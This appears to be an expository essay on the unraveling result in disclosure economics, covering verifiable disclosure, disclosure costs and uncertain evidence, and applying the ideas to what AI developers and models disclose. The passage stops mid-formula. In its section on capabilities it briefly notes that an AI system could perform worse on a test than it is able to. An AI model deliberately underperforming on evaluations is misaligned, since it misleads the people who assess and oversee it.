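# The unraveling result in disclosure economics and what an AI's silence reveals

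## Verifiable disclosure and what an AI could disclose

The unraveling result is a theorem in the economics of information about people and firms who hold a private fact that they can prove but don't have to disclose. If proving it costs nothing and everyone knows they have proof, all of them will disclose except those with the worst fact to report, and a rational observer will take silence as bad news. Economists arrived at the theorem between 1978 and 1981, in work on labour markets, takeover bids, warranties and sales talk, and it has since figured in debates over whether the law should force firms to disclose. It also suggests an argument that if some AI systems, or the companies behind them, allow inspection, the rest may have something to hide.

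### The disclosure game

Some cities give each restaurant a hygiene scorecard and let the owner choose whether to post it on the door. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes such schemes as an attempt to make disclosure cheap and verifiable. What should a customer conclude about the kitchen if there is no card on the door?

The owner is the sender, who has private information and chooses whether to disclose it. The customer is the receiver, who sees the card or the bare door and acts on what she believes. The grade is the sender's type, meaning the private fact about the sender that the receiver wants to know. The sender's and receiver's interests conflict, and in Jin and colleagues' version of the game, the sender earns more the higher the receiver's guess, while the receiver earns more the closer her guess is to the truth.

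Suppose the customer knows that of every hundred restaurants in town fifty hold an A, thirty a B and twenty a C. That is her prior belief, what she thinks before she sees the door. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising it: she weights each grade by how likely a restaurant with that grade would be to present her with what she sees. Say she expects every A restaurant to post its card, half of the B restaurants, and none of the C restaurants. Then thirty-five doors are bare, fifteen with a B behind them and twenty with a C, and

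$$P(C \mid \text{no card}) = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{0 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.57.$$

Her estimate after seeing no card is her silence belief. It is much more pessimistic than her prior, which put the chance of a C at 20%, because of which owners she expected to post. If she had expected half the owners in every grade to post, say because the other half never get round to it, there would be fifty bare doors with the same mix of grades as the whole town, and she would learn nothing from a missing card.

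The first set of expectations can't last, though. A B owner with a bare door is worse off because customers assume his kitchen is probably a C, and he could correct them by posting the card he already has. Once the B owners notice this, they all post, and customers revise what they infer from a bare door. An equilibrium is a point where this adjustment stops. Each owner does what serves him best given how customers interpret the door, and customers interpret it in a way that fits what owners do. In the basic game's equilibrium, only C owners leave the door bare, if any do.

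This loose definition of equilibrium allows some odd cases. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes one in which the buyer ignores whatever a salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither gains by changing course alone. Milgrom excludes this case by requiring a sequential equilibrium, in which the buyer acts in his own interest after any report, including one he did not expect. Under this rule, a customer who sees an A on the door can't ignore it.

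*False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) points out that many restaurants with an A grade don't display their grade card, although the theorem predicts that they would.

### Verifiable disclosure, cheap talk and costly signals

The argument works only if the card is genuine. Verifiable disclosure is a statement backed by proof, so the sender can withhold the fact but can't misstate it. Milgrom's salesman may report or conceal any of his data about the product, but he can't misreport it, either because the buyer can watch a demonstration or because the law requires truth in advertising. In Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a guarantee has the same effect. A diamond seller states the weight in writing and takes the stone back if an objective party finds it lighter. The check can therefore come after the sale, as long as it is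 inexpensive and a third party can make it. A third party can't check a promise that the product will "make the buyer happy." Nor can anyone check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, another of Grossman's examples, because it is too vague.

A ban on lying still allows vagueness. The owner of a one-ounce diamond can truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or he can say nothing. Milgrom represents every report as a set of possibilities that must include the truth. A precise report is a set with one member, and silence is the set of all possibilities. Most real reports fall between the two. Milgrom notes that if a salesman says his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that uses those words to announce that its model has passed a safety test.

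Milgrom also makes an assumption he calls extreme, that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can tell when the seller is holding something back. Restaurant customers are in roughly this position if they know that every kitchen in town has a scorecard. If they don't know that, the lack of a scorecard on the door might only mean that the inspector hasn't visited.

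Cheap talk is a costless statement that the receiver cannot check. A restaurant's window sign that reads "cleanest kitchen in town" is an example. The owner of a filthy kitchen could hang the same sign, so it gives a customer little reason to change her prior belief. (Cheap talk can carry information when the two sides want much the same thing, but that is not the restaurant's situation.) An AI system's statement that "my goals are harmless" is also cheap talk unless something outside the statement backs it up. Without such backing, the statement would tell people little, so an AI's refusal to make it shouldn't alarm them much.

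A costly signal need not prove anything directly. It persuades because it would cost a worse type more to send. The standard case is the economist Michael Spence's account of education, in which talented workers buy more schooling than less talented ones to show employers their ability. For a restaurant, a promise to pay a large sum to any diner who falls ill could serve as such a signal, because it would cost a clean kitchen almost nothing and ruin a dirty one. The better types bear an expense to be believed, which an owner with an A on a card does not have to do.

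Costly misreporting falls between verifiable disclosure and cheap talk. Jiang's *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides on what managers tell the stock market, lists all three. In costly misreporting, the manager can report something other than what he observed, but he incurs a cost for doing so. Much of what companies publish about themselves is probably of this kind. The unraveling result in its clean form applies to verifiable disclosure, and it weakens as misreporting becomes less costly.

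### Four papers, 1978 to 1981

All four founding papers deal with a problem that George Akerlof made famous in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones pay a price for average quality, so the owners of good cars keep them, and the market fills with "lemons". In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) argued that people with above-average quality could get a certificate instead of leaving the market. His examples come from the labour market, where he wrote that certification "unravels from the top down", an early use of the word that now names the result. Harbaugh and To cite the note both for the standard result and as one of the models in which sending a message has a cost, so a sender with mediocre news doesn't bother. Unlike the card on the restaurant door, Viscusi's certificate was therefore not quite free.

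In *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, Hart and Grossman (1980) analysed what happens when someone making a tender offer, a public bid to buy a company's shares, has to state their purpose.

A year later Grossman generalized that result to product quality. Some people argued that sellers mislead buyers by withholding information they could disclose at almost no cost, and that the law should therefore compel disclosure. Grossman asked what such a law would add to a law against lying. He thought the answer was fairly obvious in a competitive market, since a good seller whom buyers grouped with the bad ones would disclose his quality and charge more. So he studied the case most favourable to concealment, in which a monopolist sells a new product to customers who have no experience of it and will never deal with him again. He found that even this seller cannot mislead customers who reason correctly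 about his motives.

The paper's other half concerns quality that nobody can cheaply describe or check, such as how well a car is built. The seller can then offer a warranty against something observable, a breakdown, and buyers become suspicious of any warranty that is less than full. Grossman argues that this isn't signalling, though it looks similar. In Spence's model of warranties, there are many sellers, and buyers already know how warranties and quality go together across the market. Grossman's model has one seller, who stays honest because of what buyers would conclude if he offered less.

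Milgrom's paper is mostly about how to define "good news" mathematically so that economists could prove things about it. The salesman is the third of four applications; the others are share prices, pay for performance and auctions. Milgrom introduced the salesman's problem as an example of a "persuasion game", a class that he meant to include courtroom battles and regulatory decisions. He wanted such games to show when a buyer should rely on a salesman and when the buyer should pay to find things out for himself. The buyer in the model ends in what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable. Jiang's slides credit Grossman and Milgrom with showing the result independently, but Milgrom gives Grossman more credit in a footnote, describing his own argument as essentially the one in a working paper that Grossman had circulated in 1980.

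### What there is to disclose about an AI

The restaurant owner knows the grade, holds the card that proves it, decides whether to post it, and gains or loses customers as a result. The founding models assume that one party does all of this. With an AI system, the knowledge, the proof, the decision and the stakes are usually split among different parties, and the split depends on the information to be disclosed.

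A model's weights are the very large array of numbers that training produces and that largely determines how the model responds. The developer keeps them on machines it owns or rents and decides whether to publish them. Some developers do, and anyone can then have a copy. A deployed model ordinarily cannot read its own weights, let alone hand them over. It also runs with other code and often a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business writes when it builds a product on another company's model. The business decides whether to release that prompt. The agents in some game-theoretic work are much simpler. They are short programs that play against other short programs, and because the code is the whole agent, its owner can show all of it to the other side.

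The developer holds most of the training record (the data, the rewards, the intermediate versions of the model, and the engineers' notes), though contractors and data vendors hold parts of it. The developer decides whether to release it, as far as its contracts allow. Training shapes the model, but the model has no record of it to consult.

Logs of conduct record what the system wrote, which commands it ran and which files it accessed. Whoever runs the system normally keeps them, whether that is the developer or a business that runs a published model on its own computers. The holder decides whether to disclose them, and has to consider the privacy of the users whose words the logs contain.

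Information about a system's capabilities is spread across several parties. The developer and outside testers each have their own test results, though agreements sometimes restrict what the outside testers can publish, and users discover a fair amount by trying things. Capabilities are also the one item over which the system's own behaviour has real influence, because a capability shows only when the system uses it, and a system could perform worse on a test than it is able to.

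Goals are the hardest case and, for many purposes, the one that matters. The health department has a record of a restaurant's grade, but nobody has a record of a trained model's goals. A developer can publish the goals it tried to instil, but this discloses only its intentions. Whatever goals the model has, if "goals" is the right word, are implicit in its weights, and it may be that neither the developer nor the model can identify them. The model can describe its goals in words, but that is cheap talk. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could in principle explain his contribution to ulcer research to a patient, but would first have to give the patient four years of medical school. Publishing a model's weights to someone who wants to know its goals seems similar.

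So for nearly everything that could serve as proof, a company decides whether to disclose it. The complaint that "a well-intentioned AI would have opened its weights" wrongly blames the AI for the company's decision.

### Whose silence it is

Suppose a retailer builds a shopping assistant on another company's model. A user asks whether the retailer earns more from the brands the assistant recommends, and the assistant declines to answer.

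The system may have the relevant facts and withhold them without having been told to. If the type in question is the system's own goals, this kind of silence bears on it most directly. Alternatively, the retailer, as operator, may have written in the system prompt that the assistant must not discuss commercial arrangements. The retailer is then the sender, and any suspicion should fall on it. The assistant may also lack the facts, because they concern how the developer trained the model to rank products and the developer has never released them. In that case the silence is the developer's, even though the developer is not part of the conversation.

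The user may see the same words in each case. A waiter who won't discuss the hygiene grade may be hiding something, but the manager may have told him not to discuss it, or he may never have seen the card. It would be unfair to judge his character by a grade the owner keeps in a drawer.

Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. A refusal should shift the user's belief about the system's goals by the ratio

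$$\frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{bad goals})}{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{good goals})}.$$

If the operator has ordered the refusal and both kinds of system would comply, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the refusal doesn't change the prior. A developer's silence can still be evidence about the system, since the developer may be withholding test results that it would rather not show. But that inference depends on what the developer knows and stands to lose, not on what the system wants.

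The boundaries are blurry in practice because developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. Such a refusal looks like the system's own choice because nobody orders it at the time, but the developer made that choice in advance. As evidence about the system, it is closer to an operator's instruction, because a system with good goals and the same training would refuse too. The refusals that would be informative about the system itself are those that neither the operator nor the developer asked for. To identify them, an observer would need to know both what the system prompt contains and what the developer trained the model to withhold.

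## Why silence is read as the worst news

From here on, we assume that one party knows the fact, has proof of it and alone decides whether to show that proof, as the restaurant owner does. The unraveling result then takes a few lines to derive, and the steps make it fairly easy to see where the result could fail.

### The theorem and its proof

In the version Jin and colleagues use, the sender's type is a random draw from a finite set of numbers, each with a positive probability, and higher numbers are better. The receiver knows only the probabilities. The sender must either prove his type exactly or say nothing. The receiver then estimates the type. She wants her estimate to be accurate, while the sender wants it to be high, whatever his type.

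The theorem is that in every sequential equilibrium, all types except the lowest disclose, and a receiver who sees no disclosure infers that the sender is the lowest type.

To prove it, take any equilibrium and let $S$ be the set of types that stay silent. The receiver can't tell them apart, so she gives them all the same estimate, an average of the types in $S$:

$$e(S) = \sum_{t \in S} w_t\, t, \qquad w_t > 0, \quad \sum_{t \in S} w_t = 1,$$

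where $w_t$ is the probability she gives to type $t$ after silence. Suppose $S$ contains at least two distinct types, and call the highest of them $\bar{t}$. An average that gives some weight to smaller numbers is less than the largest number, so $e(S) < \bar{t}$. But a sender of type $\bar{t}$ could disclose and receive the estimate $\bar{t}$. He gains by doing so, which contradicts the assumption that his silence was part of an equilibrium. So no silent group with two distinct types survives.

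At most one type is left in $S$, and it must be the lowest. If the only silent type were a higher one, receivers would infer that type from silence, and the lowest type would also stay silent to be mistaken for it.

The lowest type is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent because receivers estimate him at the bottom either way, so the theorem doesn't determine which he does. If all the C owners post their cards, nobody is silent, but receivers must still be ready to treat a silent person as the lowest type. If they would estimate any higher, the C owners would do better by taking their cards down.

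Unraveling can fail for a technical reason if the receiver's choices are too coarse. Suppose types 1 and 2 are silent and equally likely, and the receiver may name only whole numbers. Her best estimate would be 1.5, but she has to choose 1 or 2, which are equally good guesses. If she chooses 2, type 2 has no reason to disclose, and both types stay silent. Jin and colleagues let receivers guess in half units to rule this out.

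### Five types

Suppose there are five types, numbered 1 to 5 and equally likely. Start by imagining that everyone is silent.

| Silent types | Estimate after silence | Types that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

When everyone is silent, type 3 receives exactly the estimate he deserves and has no reason to disclose. He gains by disclosing only after types 4 and 5 have disclosed and the estimate has fallen to 2. Once he discloses, the estimate falls to 1.5, so type 2 gains by disclosing too. This chain of reasoning is the unraveling. The rows of the table are steps in the reasoning and need not happen one after another. A sender of type 2 who can work through the table will disclose immediately, without waiting for the others.

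The starting probabilities affect which types disclose at each step, but not the final result. Suppose that 96% of senders are type 5 and the other four types make up 1% each. If everyone were silent, the estimate would be 4.9, so a type 5 would gain only a tenth of a point by disclosing, but that is enough for him to disclose. The estimate for silent senders then falls to 2.5, so types 3 and 4 disclose, and then type 2 does. Receivers end up certain that a silent sender is type 1, even though only 1% of senders are.

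Jiang gives the same argument for a firm whose value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The market first prices a silent firm at 1/2, so firms worth more than that disclose, the price of silence falls to 1/4, then to 1/8, and so on without ever quite reaching zero. A shorter route is to look for a disclosure threshold, the type above which a sender discloses and below which it stays silent. A firm exactly at the threshold $v^*$ must be indifferent between disclosing and accepting the price of silence, so

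$$v^* = E[v \mid v \le v^*] = \frac{v^*}{2},$$

and the only solution is $v^* = 0$.

Milgrom's own proof works differently, and it also covers vague reports. In equilibrium, no seller does worse than he would by telling everything, so the buyer's estimate of each product is at least as high as the facts warrant. But a buyer who reasons correctly must be right on average, so if none of his estimates is too low, none can be too high either. One seller can look better than he is by staying silent only if another looks worse than he is, and the second seller can always prevent that by telling everything.

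### When silence is bad news

Much of Milgrom's paper is about what it means for one piece of news to be better than another. He calls an observation $x$ more favourable than an observation $y$ if $x$ leads to a better posterior belief from any prior that leaves room for doubt. "Better" here means that anyone whose payoff rises with the type would rather take the gamble after $x$ than the gamble after $y$. He proves that this holds exactly when, for every pair of types with $\theta' > \theta$,

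$$\frac{f(x \mid \theta')}{f(x \mid \theta)} > \frac{f(y \mid \theta')}{f(y \mid \theta)},$$

where $f(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability of observing $x$ when the type is $\theta$. So $x$ has to favour the higher type more strongly than $y$ does, whichever two types one compares. News is neutral if it is equally likely under every type. It is good if it becomes more likely as the type rises, and bad if it becomes less likely. Milgrom's example is a system with an unknown failure rate, for which a period without a failure is good news.

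A customer can treat silence as an observation like any other. If better kitchens are more likely to post their cards, a bare door is bad news in any town, however many good kitchens it has. If kitchens of every grade are equally likely to post, a bare door is neutral. If the best and worst kitchens tend not to post but the middling ones do, a bare door is neither good nor bad news in Milgrom's sense, because whether it raises or lowers the customer's estimate of the kitchen depends on the customer's prior.

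Silence is bad news whenever better senders are less likely to be silent. Only the full unraveling argument justifies the much stronger conclusion that a silent sender is the worst type.

### The sceptical receiver

Grossman uses the example of a seller of boxed apples to explain how a buyer should treat a vague report. The buyer can see that the box holds anywhere from zero to a hundred apples, and she knows the seller has counted them. If the seller labels the box "at least six", she should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, she should conclude it is empty.

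The buyer's general rule is to assume the worst type consistent with the seller's report. A seller who truthfully says that his quality is third, sixth or seventh from the bottom of the scale gets the price of the third. Silence is consistent with every type, so a silent seller gets the price of the lowest. If the buyer follows this rule, the seller can do no better than state his true quality or say that it is at least that high.

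The buyer needs some knowledge to apply the rule. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition among interested parties may be unnecessary for bringing out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If she isn't, competition is generally not enough, except when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. She has to know about the variables to recognize which fact is missing. For example, a tourist who has never heard of hygiene scorecards doesn't notice that a restaurant's door lacks one.

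A sceptical receiver should also allow for what the sender was able to report. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data, such as three test results out of ten. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman presents his three best results, and the buyer assumes that each of the other seven is no better than the worst of those three. She doesn't assume the seven are terrible, because he had no room to present them. But if he presents only two results when he could have presented three, she assumes the worst about everything he left out.

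In his analysis of warranties, Grossman applies the same scepticism to quality that nobody can easily prove. Suppose a machine is worth \$100 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks down, and the buyer's best alternative purchase would leave him \$20 better off. If the machine comes with a full warranty that pays \$100 on a breakdown, the buyer is willing to pay \$80. He will be \$20 better off whether or not it breaks down, so he doesn't need to know how reliable it is.

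Suppose the seller instead asks for \$70 and offers a warranty that pays only \$60. Compared with the full contract, he gives up \$10 on every sale and saves \$40 on every breakdown, so he comes out ahead only if the machine breaks down more than a quarter of the time. At those breakdown rates, the buyer loses on average, and is even worse off if he dislikes risk. The buyer should therefore infer from the offer that the machine is unreliable, and refuse it. A partial warranty here plays the same role as silence in the disclosure game. Grossman concludes that even a monopolist offers full cover.

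### What each assumption supports

Jiang lists two conditions for the result: the market knows the manager has information, and disclosure costs nothing. The full argument depends on at least five conditions.

Unraveling requires proof, because the best member of a silent group can separate himself from the group only by proving his type. The proof can be inexact, such as "at least six apples", as long as no worse type could produce it.

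Disclosure must also be free, because the best member of the silent group discloses only if the rise in the receiver's estimate is worth more to him than the cost. This rise is smaller for lower types. In the five-type example, type 5 gains two points by leaving the original silent group, but type 2, the last to leave, gains only half a point, so even a small cost could stop the unraveling before it is complete.

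Unraveling requires receivers to know that the sender has proof. Otherwise, the silent group may include good types who have nothing to show, which raises the group's average. The best member of a silent group then won't always leave it. Milgrom suggested modelling this by making the number of facts the salesman holds random and impossible to verify, but he didn't pursue it.

Receivers must also know that the sender wants to look better. They use this to work out who will leave the silent group and which way to adjust their estimate of those who remain. If some owners of excellent kitchens don't care what customers think, and customers can't tell who those owners are, they have no reason to assume that a restaurant with nothing posted on its door has the worst kind of kitchen.

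Finally, the proof assumes that receivers reason correctly, so that their estimate after silence is the true average of the silent types, and that each sender predicts that estimate. Predicting it is harder for some types than for others. Type 5 gains by disclosing unless he expects receivers to take silence as certain proof of a 5. Type 3 gains only if he expects receivers to have worked out that types 4 and 5 will disclose. Type 2 must also expect them to have anticipated type 3's reasoning. The chain of reasoning is longest for the lowest types, so if ordinary people fall short, one would expect them to do so there first.

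### Partial proof and other preferences

Evidence often separates some types but not others. If the health department issued only a "pass" certificate, and both A and B kitchens qualified, a door without one would still indicate a C, but an A owner could no longer prove that his kitchen was better than a B. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) credits Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) with introducing this kind of partial verifiability, and cites both their work and Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) for cases in which partial proof prevents full revelation.

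In Escudé's model, the sender starts out knowing no more than the receiver and secretly chooses what to find out. The receiver ends up learning everything the sender learned, even when proof is only partial, as long as the sender can prove some news that is better than the prior. But the sender can still choose not to learn things he would rather not have to reveal, so full disclosure can leave the receiver without full knowledge of the matter.

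Changing what senders want can disrupt unraveling more than weakening their proof can. Suppose the same five types all want the estimate to be as close to 3 as possible, like a job applicant who wants to seem neither underqualified nor overqualified. If everyone is silent, the estimate is 3, and nobody can improve on it. Silence is then neutral news, and there is no unraveling.

Yet full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game. Suppose receivers take silence to mean type 1. Types 2, 3 and 4 then gain by disclosing, type 5 loses nothing, and only type 1 stays silent, as receivers assumed. The original theorem is powerful because it rules out every outcome except one, but here the meaning of silence depends on which equilibrium people are in.

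In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) argue that some of these equilibria are implausible. In their example, a centrist incumbent knows whether the state of the world favours a left-wing or a right-wing challenger, and a voter considers the two equally likely. The voter gets 1 from electing the challenger the state favours, 0 from electing the other, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If the incumbent reveals the state, the voter replaces him with the challenger it favours. If he says nothing and the voter keeps her prior, he stays in office, because 0.9 is more than the 0.5 she would expect from electing either challenger.

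The voter can still force the incumbent to reveal the truth if she interprets silence as strong evidence of, say, the left-wing state. He then loses whether he speaks or not. But both types of incumbent have the same incentive to stay silent, so she has no good reason to associate silence with either one. Gieczewski and Titova test an equilibrium by asking whether a group of types could announce a joint change of plan that would benefit all of them if the voter understood it correctly. Here, both types could announce that they will reveal nothing whatever the state, so she should keep her prior. Only the equilibrium in which both stay silent passes this test.

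On this reasoning, a receiver should hold silence against a type only if that type had more reason than the others to be silent.

Another of their examples combines the two kinds of silence. The sender has either high or low quality, and a second characteristic that hurts him whichever way it is revealed. A restaurant owner's politics might be like this in a divided town, where he would lose customers by declaring for either party. In the outcome that passes Gieczewski and Titova's test, the high-quality senders prove their quality and conceal the other characteristic. Customers can then infer low quality from a missing hygiene grade, but nothing about the owner's politics from a missing party poster.

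Some senders want to look better than they are, and others want to look worse. A weak army wants the enemy to think it is strong, while a strong army preparing an ambush wants to seem weak. Either would be worse off if it revealed its true strength, so both stay silent and the enemy learns nothing from their silence. In the original game, receivers could assume that a silent sender was the worst type because no other type wanted to be mistaken for it. That inference fails here because each army wants to be mistaken for the other.

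A sender may also want only to look good enough. If a customer will eat anywhere she rates at 2.5 or above, and silence leaves her estimate at 3, an owner of type 5 gains nothing by posting his card. The same could happen with a regulator who only approves or rejects.

### An equilibrium and a single case

Silence means the worst once senders and receivers have adjusted to each other, but it may not while they are still adjusting. Suppose the five types expect receivers to guess 3 for a silent sender. Types 4 and 5 disclose, types 1 and 2 stay silent, and type 3 could do either. A receiver who had just learned the theorem and guessed 1 for every silent sender would be wrong at least half the time.

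The buyers in Grossman's model have no experience with the seller, so they infer what his silence means from his motives alone. If they misjudge those motives, they have no record of his past behavior to check their judgment against.

The problem is worse if every type discloses, including the lowest. Silence then never occurs, and Bayes' rule can't determine what it would mean because the calculation would require dividing zero by zero. The pessimistic estimate supports the equilibrium but isn't based on observed cases. A receiver who encounters a silent sender should consider that one of the assumptions may be false.

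Suppose a customer is 80% confident that the five-type model describes her town, with only type 1 staying silent. She gives the other 20% to the possibility that half the owners of every type leave the door bare for reasons unrelated to quality. When she sees a bare door,

$$P(\text{type 1} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

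Her estimate of the type falls from 3 to about 1.8, and the chance of type 1 rises from 20% to 69%. The bare door is still strong evidence of a low type, but there is a 31% chance that the owner is better than the theorem implies. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that declines to publish a test result. An observer has to estimate how likely the company is to withhold a good result and how likely it is to withhold a bad one. The theorem gives those probabilities only if its assumptions hold for the company.

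## Disclosure costs and senders who may know nothing

Two of the theorem's assumptions, that disclosure is free and that receivers know the sender has proof, fail so often in ordinary business that economists have built separate models for these cases. To interpret silence, a receiver then also needs to know how much disclosure costs or how likely the sender is to have any evidence, depending on which assumption fails.

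The same example works for both models. Types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the firm values in Jiang's slides, where proof was free and the receiver's estimate after silence fell to 0. The sender's payoff is now the receiver's estimate minus any disclosure cost.

### A fixed cost

Suppose that disclosure costs every sender the same amount $c$. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983), in a paper on managers and share prices, introduced models of this kind. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives examples of such costs. A company in a lawsuit has to pay lawyers to sort and redact its documents, and a drinks maker that lists its ingredients may hand its recipe to competitors. Accountants call the drinks maker's loss a proprietary cost.

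If everyone below a threshold $t$ stays silent, the average silent type is $t/2$. A sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing, which leaves him with $t - c$, and silence, which gives him $t/2$. So

$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad t = 2c,$$

and the silence belief is $c$. With a cost of 0.1, types above 0.2 disclose and receivers put a silent sender at 0.1. With a cost of 0.3, only types above 0.6 disclose, and the silence belief is 0.3. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even a sender of type 1 would keep no more than 0.5 after paying it, and he can have 0.5 for nothing if everyone is silent. Nobody discloses, and silence is no news at all.

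With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the unraveling stops partway. If everyone starts out silent, the estimate is 0.5, so types above 0.6 gain by disclosing. Once they disclose, the estimate for those still silent falls to 0.3, and types above 0.4 disclose too, then those above 0.3, then those above 0.25. Each drop in the threshold is half the size of the one before, so the threshold approaches 0.2 without passing it.

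Some silent senders are better than receivers think. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, a sender of type 0.19 stays silent and is valued at 0.1, because disclosing would raise his valuation by only 0.09. But a receiver can't undervalue a silent sender by more than the disclosure cost $c$, since a sender undervalued by more than that would pay $c$ to disclose. This is true for any distribution of types, so a receiver who knows roughly what disclosure costs also knows roughly how much she could be undervaluing a silent sender.

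The effect of a disclosure cost depends on how large it is relative to the differences among senders. If types ran from 0 to 2 and the cost stayed at 0.1, the threshold would still be 0.2, but 10% of senders would be silent instead of 20%. Jiang solves the model for types that follow a bell curve and finds that half the senders stay silent when the cost is about 0.8 standard deviations. He also notes that the model interests empirical researchers because it implies that firms in competitive industries should disclose less if competition raises the proprietary cost.

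Jovanovic asked whether the market gives businesses enough reason to disclose, and concluded that it gives them too much. In the example, disclosure raises estimates for some senders and lowers them for others, but the average stays at 0.5. With a cost of 0.1, the 80% who disclose spend an average of 0.08 across all senders, and senders as a group gain nothing from it. Those between 0.2 and 0.6 would be better off if nobody disclosed, but each would do worse by staying silent while the others disclose. Jovanovic proposed that the government subsidize sales made without disclosure. He warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially that nobody could misrepresent anything. The example also leaves out any use that receivers might make of what they learn.

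### A sender who may have no evidence

Disclosure costs can't explain every silence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) observed that managers withhold information such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. The puzzle is why the market doesn't force managers to disclose these forecasts when it knows they often have them.

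One answer is that the market doesn't know whether a manager has a forecast at a given time. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed this into the standard version of the model, which economists call uncertain information endowment. A sender has evidence of his type with probability $p$ and none with probability $q = 1 - p$. If he has evidence, he can show it for free or stay silent. If he has none, he can only stay silent, and he can't prove that he has nothing to show.

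Let $y$ be the silence belief. Disclosure is free, so a sender with evidence shows it whenever his type is above $y$, which makes $y$ the disclosure threshold as well. To find it, use the step from Milgrom's proof that the receiver's errors must average out, here among the silent senders. Those without evidence have an average type of 0.5, so she underestimates them by $0.5 - y$. Those who are hiding evidence have types between 0 and $y$, so she overestimates them by $y/2$ on average, and they make up a share $py$ of all senders. The two errors have to cancel:

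$$q\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - y\right) = py \cdot \tfrac{y}{2}.$$

Putting $1 - q$ for $p$ and rearranging gives $q(1-y)^2 = y^2$, and therefore

$$y = \frac{\sqrt{q}}{1 + \sqrt{q}}.$$

The total share of silent senders, $q + py$, equals $\sqrt{q}$, and the chance that a silent sender is hiding something is $1 - \sqrt{q}$.

| Chance of having evidence ($p$) | Threshold and silence belief | Share of senders silent | Chance that a silent sender is hiding something |
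|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 10% | 90% |

Because of the square root, even a small doubt about whether a sender has evidence has a large effect. In the last row, only one sender in a hundred lacks evidence, but ten in a hundred are silent, because nine others withhold their evidence and receivers can't tell them from the one who has none. To halve the silence belief from there, receivers would have to cut the proportion of senders without evidence to about a quarter of its current level.

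Receivers undervalue senders who have no evidence, because other senders stay silent to hide theirs. When $p$ is 0.9, receivers estimate a silent sender's type at 0.240, though senders with no evidence have an average type of 0.5. They overvalue everyone who is hiding evidence. In the cost model, receivers undervalue some silent senders and overvalue others, but every silent sender knows their own type.

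So a receiver can have reason to treat two silences differently even when the silence beliefs are nearly the same. In the cost model, a cost of 0.1 gives a silence belief of 0.1, and in Dye's model, a 99% chance that the sender has evidence gives 0.091. No silent sender in the cost model is above 0.2, but one in twenty in Dye's model is above 0.5, because a tenth of silent senders there have no evidence and half of those are in the upper half of the scale. If the receiver's decision depends on whether the sender might be good, she needs to know more than the average. An AI company that publishes no result for some test may find the test expensive to document, or it may never have run it, and only in the second case could its model be excellent on that measure.

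Kartik and colleagues describe how receivers' estimate of a silent sender's type changes if they expect a threshold other than the equilibrium one. A higher threshold makes a silent sender more likely to be hiding something, which lowers the estimate, but it also means that better types are among those hiding, which raises it. The estimate is lowest at the equilibrium threshold. When $p$ is 0.9, it is 0.240 in equilibrium, compared with 0.287 if receivers expect a threshold of 0.1 and 0.295 if they expect 0.5. No disclosure rule could justify an estimate below 0.240, because senders without evidence are always silent, so assuming the worst of a silent sender here is a mistake about probabilities.

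Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove that, for a wide range of preferences, full disclosure is never an equilibrium when receivers are unsure whether the sender is informed. What senders hide depends on what they want. A manager who cares only about a high share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news. But some managers say they want the price to be right. Hummel and colleagues quote Warren Buffett telling his shareholders that overvaluation bothers him as much as undervaluation. A manager whose interests are this close to the investors' discloses extremely bad news, because the price would otherwise be badly wrong, and withholds moderately bad news. Investors could take his silence as fairly reassuring evidence against a catastrophe, although Hummel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet tested this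 prediction.

### Both as random costs

For decades these were two separate explanations. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, surveyed the field and found no unifying theory in it, only many small stylized models of different pieces of the problem. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, now offer one for a large part of it. In their model each sender has his own disclosure cost $\tilde{c}$, which he knows and receivers don't. He discloses if his type minus his cost is at least the silence belief $P$, so $P$ has to satisfy

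$$P = E[\tilde{x} \mid \tilde{x} < P + \tilde{c}],$$

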